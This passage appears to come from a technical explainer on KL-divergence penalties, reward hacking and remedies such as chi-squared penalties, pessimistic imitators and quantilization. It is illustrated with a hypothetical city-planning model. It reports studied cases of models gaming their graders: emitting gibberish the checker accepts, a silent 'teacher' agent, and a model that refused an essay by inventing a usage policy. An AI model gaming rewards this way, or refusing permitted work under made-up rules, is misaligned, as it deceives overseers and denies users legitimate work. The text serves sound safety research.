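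The method also has to write and score n drafts for every request, and n rises much faster than the distance. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 drafts. A trained planner needs only one draft per request and can move that far unnoticed unless staff measure the distance.

### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

In 2025, several developers removed the KL penalty when training *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out a long series of steps before answering. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites MiniMax-M1 and Magistral among the work that reports better results without the penalty. It also cites large-scale recipes that keep it, including those for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5.

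*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives the clearest reason for dropping the penalty. Reasoning models mostly learn from rules that check whether an answer is correct. Unlike a learned reward model, such a rule doesn't become less accurate when the answers become unusual, so the original reason for the penalty no longer applies. Removing it also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model during training.

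*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe for reasoning models, argues instead that the restriction is unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. That makes sense for *DAPO*, which scores a final answer 1 if it is equivalent to the known answer and −1 otherwise. With a value judge, the same fact would be a reason to keep the restriction, because a large move takes the planner out of the validated region.

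Experiments on removing the penalty have had mixed results, even on questions with known answers. Mittal and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics and found that weaker penalties generally gave better and more stable results. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing the penalty made only small differences for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. But in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without a penalty easily collapsed on spatial questions about videos. A β of just 0.0001 prevented this. A penalty that small can hardly have kept the model close to its reference, so here it seems to have stabilized training.

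Results also differ on whether reinforcement learning of this kind makes models' answers less varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites growing evidence that trained models get more questions right on the first attempt but sometimes solve fewer than the original model when both get many attempts. Mittal and colleagues found that one of their models trained without a penalty improved with many attempts as well.

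Some rewards described as "checkable" are less reliable than that term suggests. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rules with language models as checkers of mathematical answers. At each checkpoint, the researchers had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training questions as an independent test. After about 450 training iterations, the reward from one fine-tuned checker diverged from GPT-4o's grades, which later fell steeply. The trained model had learned to give gibberish or a single symbol as an answer, which the checker accepted. The rule-based checker showed no such failure. The argument for dropping the penalty therefore applies only when rules, rather than a learned model, compare the answers.

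Reports from 2026 show the same split. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes removing the KL term from reasoning training to speed up improvement. That training used pass-or-fail rewards on mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools. In a later stage, the developers trained the model on qualities such as empathy and writing, using rules and two kinds of learned reward model. The report warns that one of the two kinds is prone to exploitation, but doesn't say whether a KL penalty applied at that stage, which is the stage most like the city's problem. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics questions, explains that its developers omitted the penalty because the model and its reference didn't both fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

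Mittal and colleagues list Composer 2, a programming model from Cursor, among the systems that keep a KL term. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its developers still had to add new rewards by hand occasionally, when the model picked up habits such as putting long stretches of reasoning in code comments. These few reports don't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do.

### Does the penalty work with a language-model judge?

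An experiment by researchers at Meta and Yale comes much closer to the city's situation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score highly with one of those judges, once without a KL penalty and once at each of four penalty weights (0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). All five versions exploited the judge's errors in similar ways. The researchers add that an earlier study by Leo Gao and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from the penalty.

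This counts against the penalty as commonly used, though it doesn't show that a stronger one would fail. The training method rescales scores so that the typical spread between answers to the same request is 1. If the formula for π\* is applied to those rescaled scores, a penalty weight of 0.1 lets the odds of one answer over another grow by a factor of about 22,000 when it scores one unit higher. The bridge closure needed only a factor of 900 to overtake the bus lane. A much higher weight might have prevented the exploitation, but it would also have blocked more of the real improvement.

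In the same study, models trained against a different kind of judge, which reasons before it scores, fooled even the large model used as the ground truth. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, one of them refused, invented a usage policy that forbids writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The large model accepted the invented policy in its reasoning and gave the answer the top score of 9. An ordinary assistant would almost never write such an answer, so its density ratio should be enormous, and a distance check could flag it even though both judges approved. Liu and colleagues trained these models without a distance penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have prevented this.

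### The error stays in the score

At β = 5 the planner rarely proposes closing the bridge, but the judge still wrongly gives the closure 10 points. If staff later lower β, this uncorrected error will affect the plans again. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object that such restraints suppress potentially valuable improvement and hide the deeper question of what the system should optimize.

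*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. A planner that switches to shorter sentences may diverge from the reference by several nats without any risk to the city, while one that occasionally closes a bridge may diverge very little. In the paper's summarization experiment, raising β kept a small model closer to its reference but reduced exploration. The paper's own method, which weakens training updates where the reward model looks unreliable, reached a higher peak score than any β setting tested, as measured by a separate reward model that stood in for the true reward.

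Wang and colleagues also change the reward instead of restricting distance from the reference policy. For each of a range of reward functions close to the learned one, they compare the policy with the best policy for that function, and they train it to make the largest shortfall as small as possible. Their method's score on the stand-in for the true reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training algorithms. They still measure KL divergence, and use it to decide how much to distrust the reward model as training goes on.

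A defender of the penalty can accept most of this. The penalty works even when nobody knows where the judge's errors are, so it gives staff time to find and correct them. In the three-plan city, a planner trained at β = 5 proposes the bridge closure in about seven of every thousand drafts, so staff who read the drafts would probably discover the mistake and could then correct the judge.

Some evidence also suggests that where a policy stays matters, not just how far it may go. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested *reference resets*, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference. Resets worked better than using a low β from the start or lowering β in steps while keeping the original reference. The researchers think this is because each reset keeps the policy near the good region of the reward model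 found in the previous round.

But resets can undo the protection if the judge is wrong. Each full round of training multiplies a plan's probability by exp(U/β) again, so two rounds at β = 2 give the same policy as one round at β = 1. In the three-plan city, the probability of closing the bridge would rise from 12% after the first round to 95% after the second, even though β stayed the same. Staff who check the planner's drafts before the reset would find the bridge closure in about one draft in eight.

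## How bad plans get past a distance penalty, and the proposed repairs

With a β of 5, the planner in the three-plan city proposed the bridge closure only occasionally. But a bad plan can get past even a penalty that looks strict. Its score may be so inflated that the planner gains a lot even if it proposes the plan very rarely. A planner that makes many decisions in a row can stay close to the reference policy at every step and still end up in a situation that rarely arises under the reference policy. The reference policy may also give some probability to plans that the people it imitates would never propose.

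### Rare plans with enormous errors

If the judge overrates a plan by 1,000 points, proposing that plan once in 100 drafts raises the planner's average score by about 10 points. If the judge overrates a plan by a million points, proposing it once in 100,000 drafts produces the same gain with a much smaller change in the planner's behavior.

Whether the KL penalty also shrinks depends on how rare the overrated plans were under the reference policy. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error above t points falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows. For example, suppose the judge overrates the reference policy's plans by more than t points with probability 1/t³. If the planner raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions, its average score rises by about 10 points or more.

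| Judge overrates the plan by more than | Chance under the reference policy | Chance after optimization | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 points | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 points | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 points | 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for every heavy-tailed distribution. Let p be the chance of an error above t under the reference policy, and q = c/t the chance after optimization, where c is the desired gain. For large t, almost all of the KL divergence is q ln(q/p), which is at most (c/t) × ln(1/p). With heavy tails, p eventually exceeds e^(−at) for any positive a, so ln(1/p) is less than at and the divergence is less than c × a. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence approaches zero as t grows, no matter how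 large c is.

They call the result *catastrophic Goodhart*. If true value isn't heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can't have a noticeably better average true value. In the last row of the table, the planner writes an ordinary proposal 9,999 times out of 10,000 and an absurd one the other time. This raises its average score by 10 points without benefiting the city.

The outcome is different when errors are *light-tailed*, for example when the chance of an error above t is e^(−t/5). Gaining 10 points in the same way then requires a KL divergence of 1.68 nats with errors above 100 points and 1.94 nats with errors above 1,000, approaching 2 nats as the errors grow. Looking for rarer and larger errors therefore no longer reduces the divergence required. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, when errors are light-tailed, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited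 rise in the average error, and that this rise goes to zero as the divergence does.

Their more optimistic theorem, that weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit, also requires errors to be independent of true value. The optimized policy multiplies each plan's reference probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If X is independent of V, the second factor is the same on average for good and bad plans, so true values shift just as they would with a perfect judge. As β falls, average true value keeps rising, provided V has no upper limit and the tails are thin enough for the averages to stay finite.

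Search can fail even when the judge is right on average about plans of every quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The judge is exact except on plans with true values between −1 and 1, where its errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2. If the city accepts only plans above a minimum score and keeps raising that minimum, nearly all the accepted plans are mediocre ones with large errors, because excellent plans are much rarer. The search then stops finding better plans, even though the errors are light-tailed.

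### Tests for heavy tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Scores over a finite set of texts can't strictly be heavy-tailed, so the researchers checked whether a heavy-tailed distribution fits the observed range. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's scores on the Llama texts did too, but its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The Llama texts are the more relevant test, because nobody would use a source of random tokens as the reference policy.

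Random sampling seldom finds extreme scores, so the researchers also ran a search that repeatedly changed tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts. But the natural logarithm of its probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of

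0.01 × (1,339.70 + ln 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats,

and would gain only 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33) ≈ 0.026 points. Best-of-n sampling would need about 1.7 million drafts to move that far. So at least for this sequence, catastrophic Goodhart would be a very poor use of the KL budget.

These results are reassuring, but they cover only two fairly small models and a search of a tiny part of the possible sequences. They also leave the independence condition untested. Earlier experiments had found overoptimization in small reward models, although light tails and independence together should prevent it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence condition fails, perhaps because texts that earn inflated scores also tend to have features that people dislike.

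A designer can rule out heavy tails by putting a floor and a ceiling on the score. Judges that grade answers from 0 to 9 already have both. The drawback is that clipping hides real differences when true value varies enormously. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if its designers clipped both to the same number. If the city capped scores at 50 points, a plan worth 90 would score the same as one worth 50. A cap also limits only how much each error adds to the average, not how often the planner proposes misjudged plans. At β = 1, the bridge closure dominated the planner's proposals with an error of only ten points.

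Without a cap, a fixed KL budget may not help much. Kwa and colleagues describe a policy that can use its budget to improve its ordinary answers, give overrated answers more often, or give even more overrated ones. Once overrated answers supply most of the average score, improving ordinary answers raises the score less than using the same budget on overrated ones, so they expect true value to end up near its starting point. They stress that these policies are only one family among many with high scores, and that training might not find them.

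### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

So far the planner has written one proposal at a time. Suppose the city instead lets it run the bus network day by day. On each day that a particular route runs, the reference policy has a 0.1% chance of permanently withdrawing it, and the optimized policy has a 0.2% chance. The two policies' daily decisions are almost indistinguishable, with a KL divergence of about 0.0004 nats. But over 1,000 days, the average share of days on which the route runs falls from 63% under the reference policy to 43% under the optimized one.

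The total divergence over the whole period is still only 0.17 nats, so the penalty is a third of a point at β = 2. If the judge wrongly gives one point for each day without the route's running costs, the optimized policy gains about 200 points. The gain is much larger than the penalty because the judge's mistake adds to the score on every day after the decisions, while the penalty applies only to the decisions themselves.

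Laidlaw and colleagues propose measuring distance between *occupancy measures* instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each situation taking each action, usually with less weight on the distant future:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E[Σ γᵗ × 1{situation s and action a at time t}],

where the 1{…} is 1 when the policy is in situation s and takes action a, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In the bus example, with equal weight on each of the 1,000 days, the divergence between the shares of days with and without the route is 0.08 nats, roughly 200 times the divergence on a single day.

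One example uses a simulator of diabetes patients, in which a policy decides how much insulin to give. The proxy reward puts too much weight on saving money on insulin. One optimized policy was only slightly more likely than the reference policy to give a little less insulin at each step, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost any penalty on differences between action probabilities, not just KL divergence, can fail this way. For each such penalty, they construct an environment where a policy improves the penalized score but lowers true reward. As in the bus example, the construction doubles a small chance of an irreversible change. For a chatbot that receives a single prompt and gives a single answer, the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent, so the distinction matters mainly for systems that act over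 many steps.

Occupancy measures are harder to compute, because a model gives the probability of its next action but not the share of time it will spend in a situation. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell situations the optimized policy visits from those the reference policy visits. The training program uses this network's confidence to estimate the density ratio, then calculates the penalty from that estimate. The estimate is another learned quantity that can be wrong, and it is probably least reliable in situations the reference policy seldom visits.

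### Charging for the density ratio itself

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so making a plan a million times likelier adds only twice as much per draft as making it a thousand times likelier. *Chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1:

χ² = Σ π(plan) × [π(plan)/π₀(plan)] − 1.

Chi-squared divergence is the coverage coefficient minus 1. In the table of heavy-tailed errors, as the planner turned to rarer and more overrated plans, KL divergence fell from 1.06 to 0.0024 nats, while chi-squared divergence rose from about 10,000 to about 10 million.

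The difference also shows in the three-plan city. If the objective is E[U] − (β/2) × χ², the best policy multiplies each plan's reference probability by

1 + (U − Ū)/β,

where Ū is the reference policy's average score, so long as this is never negative. The factor grows in proportion to the score, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

| β | Timetable, KL penalty | Bridge closure, KL penalty | Timetable, chi-squared penalty | Bridge closure, chi-squared penalty |
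|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.8% | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 12.2% | 14.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 95.0% | 18.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 54.0% | 5.0% |

The same β isn't equally strict for the KL and chi-squared penalties, so rows with the same β aren't directly comparable. Still, no KL setting gets the planner to propose the better timetable more than 14% of the time, while a chi-squared penalty reaches 54%, with the planner proposing the bridge closure 5% of the time. Best-of-n with ten drafts does better than either penalty here.

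Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from chi-squared divergence. Let r be the correlation between proxy score and true value under the reference policy, ΔU and ΔV the changes in their averages after optimization, and σ_U and σ_V their standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The proof rescales both quantities to a standard deviation of 1 and subtracts r times the true value from the proxy score. The remainder, the part of the score that true value doesn't explain, has a variance of 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average can't change by more than √((1 − r²)χ²).

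City staff could estimate r by comparing the judge's scores with the panel's ratings on the test plans. Suppose the planner's average score rises by 1.5 standard deviations with a chi-squared divergence of 4. If r is 0.9, true value must have risen by at least 0.7 standard deviations. If r is 0.5, the bound is negative, so the city has no guarantee of improvement. The bound also requires finite standard deviations, so it fails when the tails are heavy enough, and it excludes any plan that the reference policy would never propose.

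Even when the judge is well correlated with true value, the guarantee may fail to certify any improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both the score and true value, but no policy makes the right-hand side positive. In such a case, a planner that maximized the right-hand side would do no worse than the reference policy, but the city would miss the improvement.

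They tested the penalties in five environments. Two are the traffic and insulin simulators. In a third, a policy sets lockdown rules during a simulated pandemic, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions. The fourth is a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes appear watered. The fifth is the chatbot trained against a small reward model. The results are median true rewards over five runs, each at the penalty weight that worked best:

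| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The strongest result was for insulin, where the chi-squared penalty on occupancy came close to the −43,400 of a policy trained on the true reward, while the KL penalty on actions did no better than the reference policy. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on the occupancy of situations alone did best of the penalties, at −10.24, which suggests that measuring outcomes mattered more than switching to chi-squared divergence. Training on the true reward reached −2.65 there, so every penalty missed most of the possible improvement.

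The chatbot experiment compares the KL and chi-squared divergences most directly, because distances between actions and between occupancy measures are the same in that setting. The results for the two differ by 0.13, which is less than the typical variation between runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues could also use the true reward to choose the best penalty weight, which a city could not do. They did find that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights, which would make it less risky to choose a weight without knowing the true reward.

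Huang and colleagues favor chi-squared divergence because, they argue, it measures how well a judge's accuracy carries over to a new policy. In the simplest form of their argument, the judge's average absolute error on the optimized policy's plans is at most √C times its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's plans, where C is the coverage coefficient. If the judge's root-mean-square error is 4 points and C is 9, the average absolute error after optimization is at most 12 points. A chi-squared penalty therefore penalizes the planner for moving to plans where the data provide less information about the judge's errors, which makes it a form of pessimism.

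They also show that if scores span a range R, their penalty limits every density ratio to roughly 1 + R/β, while a KL penalty allows ratios up to exp(R/β). With R = 10 and β = 1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

In one of their examples, a learner has n comparisons between plans from the reference policy. Half the time, the policy proposes a safe plan worth 0.5. It also has two rare plans, each with probability 1/(2n), one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Its remaining plans are all worth 0. There is a substantial chance that neither rare plan appears in the data, so the learned judge may swap their values.

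With n = 1,000 and β at about 0.072, the KL-penalized policy then proposes the worthless rare plan half the time, compared with about 0.4% of the time for the policy with Huang and colleagues' penalty. A larger β would help here, but the same paper gives a more elaborate example in which the KL penalty fails at every β.

Huang and colleagues turned this into a method by changing one line of *direct preference optimization*, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They replaced the logarithm of the density ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. In a preliminary experiment, a model with a billion parameters wrote summaries, and GPT-4o compared them with a baseline. At a standard setting, both methods won about 56% of comparisons. With β ten times smaller and after four passes through the data, the original method won 0.5% and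 the new one 51.6%.

Their guarantee assumes that people's preferences come from one underlying score per answer. But a city's residents might prefer bus lanes to parking charges, parking charges to cycle lanes, and cycle lanes to bus lanes, which no set of scores can represent. Huang and colleagues prove that if such general preferences are possible, no algorithm can guarantee good results from data about a single good policy.

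Chi-squared divergence also grows very quickly with the length of a text. If each of 1,000 independent word choices has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, their combined chi-squared divergence is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 21,000, while their combined KL divergence is below 10 nats. A harmless change of style could therefore use up a chi-squared budget that staff meant for new policies.

### Why a learned reference leaves room for strange plans

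Staff would ideally measure distance from the behavior of people they trust, such as experienced city planners who would never cut off the only hospital. In practice, they measure it from a model that imitates those people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a planning system can stay close to the model while behaving very differently from the people.

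Suppose the trusted planners would never propose the closure, but the imitation proposes it once in 1,000 drafts. A planner that matches the imitation exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it but an infinite divergence from the trusted planners. Ordinary imitation training does little to prevent this, because it mainly penalizes the model for giving too little probability to things the trusted planners do. The divergence it minimizes, that of the trusted planners from the model, is only about 0.001 nats here.

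Cohen and colleagues argue that more training data would not remove all such mistakes, even for an ideal learner. They study a Bayesian imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and initially gives more weight to shorter programs. This is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized method that no real computer can run.

The city's planners might always write in their usual way, or they might do so only until a bridge first collapses and from then on write whatever the judge scores highest. If no bridge in the archive has ever collapsed, both hypotheses fit every archived proposal equally well. More proposals from before any collapse can't change the hypotheses' relative weights, which depend only on the lengths of the programs that encode them. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the first one's.

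The optimized planner can exploit this by writing whatever scores highest once a bridge collapses. The total penalty over its lifetime is at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14 nats. It doesn't keep growing, because after a few such proposals the imitator predicts more of them. A real program would need more than 20 extra bits, which would raise this limit, but the planner would still incur the penalty only once for a permanent change in behavior.

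The theorem generalizes this: after any unprecedented event, some policy gets as close as desired to the best possible score. The bound on its KL divergence depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the scoring rule and a number linked to the target score, with a small constant for the rest of the program. The bound doesn't depend on how careful the imitated people were, or directly on how much data the imitator has seen, though fewer simple events remain unprecedented as the data grows.

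This improvement is very slow. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment to see whether a language model, which isn't a Solomonoff inductor, also leaves room for simple, unlikely behavior when used as the imitator. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The open language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's reference policy. Each student reply earned the agent between 0 and 1 points, based on a small sentiment model's rating of how positive it was. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

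A fixed penalty per token had been hard to tune. Either the reward outweighed it once the agent found a good strategy, or the agent never started to learn. The researchers instead gave the agent a KL budget for the whole conversation, 10 or 20 nats depending on the run, and designed the policy so that it couldn't exceed this.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student usually said nothing in return, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 points. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, because shorter turns left room for more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't fully adopt this strategy, but it used nearly all of its budget to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

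GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and judged the trained teacher's better than the reference model's in only 15.3% of pairs at a budget of 10 nats and 11.3% at 20 nats. These results come from three runs at each budget. The researchers discarded a fourth run at 10 nats because its trained agent earned much less reward.

Most of the penalty came from the first few empty replies, and continued silence added little to it. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the total divergence budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token had fallen. They therefore advise developers to track total divergence, since the average per token can look small even when behavior has changed permanently.

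A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a behavior with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If that is right, the agent was much further from real teachers than from Mixtral. This is an informed guess, because nobody can measure the agent's distance from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data.

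The agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event. One step of the theory predicts that the agent's behavior would be simple because it scores well, and the researchers acknowledge that this isn't why silence is simple. But the experiment does support the claim that an optimizer can, with little distance penalty, push an imitator into a simple pattern that the humans it imitates would hardly ever show.

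A chi-squared penalty would penalize such a switch much more heavily. If a behavior has a probability of 1 in 22,000 under the reference policy, adopting it every time adds 10 nats of KL divergence but about 22,000 units of chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared limit of 1 would allow it only about 0.7% of the time. But the experiment tested only KL limits, and a chi-squared penalty would still measure distance from the imitation. If the imitation wrongly proposed closing the bridge in 1% of drafts, neither penalty would penalize the planner for doing the same.

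### An imitator that asks for help

The repair that Cohen and colleagues propose changes the reference policy. Their *pessimistic imitator*, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, keeps a set of hypotheses that still have enough weight after the data. Instead of averaging their predictions, it gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses about the city's planners remain:

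| Plan | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lane | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Better timetable | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Bridge closure | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask staff | – | – | – | 0.12 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.88, and with the remaining probability of 0.12, the imitator asks a human what to do. It asks more often when the hypotheses disagree more. Because hypothesis C gives the bridge closure zero probability, a planner with any finite KL budget relative to this imitator cannot propose it.

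Because the imitator uses the minimum probability across the set of descriptions, it never gives an action a higher probability than the city's planners would, as long as the true description of them is in the set. The optimized policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the real planners. A budget of 10 nats relative to the imitator therefore keeps the policy within 10 nats of the planners and prevents it from doing anything they would never do.

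The true description has to be among the hypotheses from the start. If it is, the designer can make the chance of ever dropping it as small as they like by lowering the weight at which the imitator discards a hypothesis. But a lower threshold keeps more hypotheses in the set, so they disagree more often and the imitator asks for help more often.

An earlier theorem shows that, for the imitator alone, the cube of the probability of asking for help, summed over all time, is finite. Requests must therefore eventually become rare, though this may take a long time. An optimizer that uses the imitator as its reference policy must also be able to decline to act, because sometimes no policy stays within the budget. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving an interrupted sequence a score of zero, which encourages the optimizer to act whenever the budget allows it.

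The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator or a faithful approximation of it, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. Training several imitators and using the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action might be a start. But if they all wrongly assigned some probability to the bridge closure, the lowest value would still be above zero. The researchers are reluctant to endorse this shortcut where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the imitators cover every relevant hypothesis.

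## Sampling from the best fraction of ordinary plans: quantilization

A KL penalty limits how much the planner changes on average, but a rare plan can still become thousands of times more likely. Staff can instead cap every plan's density ratio by changing how they choose among the reference policy's drafts. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out such a rule in 2015 and called it *quantilization*. MIRI's *New paper* describes the rule as picking at random from the top few percent of a trusted distribution of actions, sorted by how well they score. A system that follows this rule is a *quantilizer*.

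To run a quantilizer with q = 0.1, staff draw many drafts from the reference policy, rank them by the judge's score, keep the best tenth and pick one of those at random. A smaller q means stronger optimization. At q = 1, staff keep every draft, so the city gets an ordinary proposal. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer gets closer to always picking the highest-scoring plan the reference policy could propose. If identical drafts straddle the cutoff, staff keep only enough of them to fill the fraction.

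In the three-plan city, the best tenth of drafts consists of the bridge closure (0.1% of all drafts) and the better timetable (9.9%). At q = 0.1 the quantilizer samples from this tenth, so it proposes the timetable 99% of the time and the closure 1% of the time. Raising the closure's score from ten points to a million would not change these figures, because the closure already ranks first.

To see the effect on true value, suppose that closing the bridge would really leave the city 40 points worse off:

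| q | Bus lane | Better timetable | Bridge closure | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 1.09 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.90 | −3.10 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.00 | −40.00 |

Quantilization doesn't prevent overoptimization if q is too small. At q = 0.1, however, it does better than best-of-ten sampling. Both propose the closure 1% of the time, but best-of-ten proposes the timetable only 64% of the time, because it returns a bus lane whenever all ten drafts are bus lanes.

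### Why the cap holds, and why no rule beats it

A quantilizer keeps plans with a total reference probability of q and scales their probabilities up until they add up to 1. If Q is its policy, every plan satisfies

Q(plan) ≤ π₀(plan) / q.

Let c(plan) be the plan's *hidden cost*, meaning harm that the judge's score leaves out. It is never negative, so multiplying both sides by it and adding up over all plans gives

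Σ Q(plan) × c(plan) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(plan) × c(plan).

The expected hidden cost is at most ten times that of the reference policy at q = 0.1, and at most 100 times at q = 0.01. These limits hold even if staff don't know which plans carry the cost. In the table, the closure's hidden cost of 50 points averages 0.05 points under the reference policy and 0.5 points at q = 0.1, exactly ten times as much.

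Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher average score under the same limit on worst-case expected cost. Suppose a rule makes one plan 20 times likelier than it is under the reference policy. If that plan carries all the hidden cost, the expected cost also rises 20-fold. To guarantee at most a tenfold rise wherever the cost lies, a rule must therefore make no plan more than ten times likelier. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 gets the highest average score under that cap by giving the best-scoring plan ten times its reference probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities total 1.

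The random choice is essential. If the reference policy spreads its proposals evenly over a million plans, always taking the plan at the 95th percentile makes that plan a million times more likely. Its score is good but not suspiciously good, yet it may be the one plan with a hidden, disastrous flaw. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes a similar point about methods that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behavior. When the possible actions form a continuum, the worst-case loss of such a method has no limit.

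The guarantee assumes that staff know the average hidden cost but not which drafts carry it. If they had good reason to think that the judge's worst errors were at the top of the ranking, they could discard the best 0.1% of drafts and sample from the next 10%, which would rule out the bridge closure. Without that knowledge, discarding those drafts would lower the average score without improving the worst case.

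### Many choices in a row

Suppose that disasters make up one in a million of the reference policy's plans and that staff set q at 0.001. The chance of a disaster is then at most one in 1,000 for each choice. If the city makes 1,000 independent choices this way, the chance of at least one disaster can reach

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

compared with about 0.1% for 1,000 choices by the reference policy. So a limit that seems strict for one proposal can be far too loose for a system that makes decisions all day.

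Quantilizing each decision separately can increase the risk even more when a disaster takes several decisions. Suppose the city has two bridges, and the reference policy closes each one 0.1% of the time, independently, so it closes both one time in a million. Closing one is a nuisance, but closing both cuts the city in half. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that handles each decision separately may close each bridge 1% of the time and both one time in 10,000, a hundredfold increase. If staff instead draw pairs of decisions from the reference policy, rank the pairs and sample from the best tenth, the chance of closing both is at most one in 100,000.

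Over n separate decisions, quantilizing can make a combination of choices up to (1/q)ⁿ times more likely. Even with a mild q of 0.5, twenty decisions can make it about a million times more likely. MIRI accordingly lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

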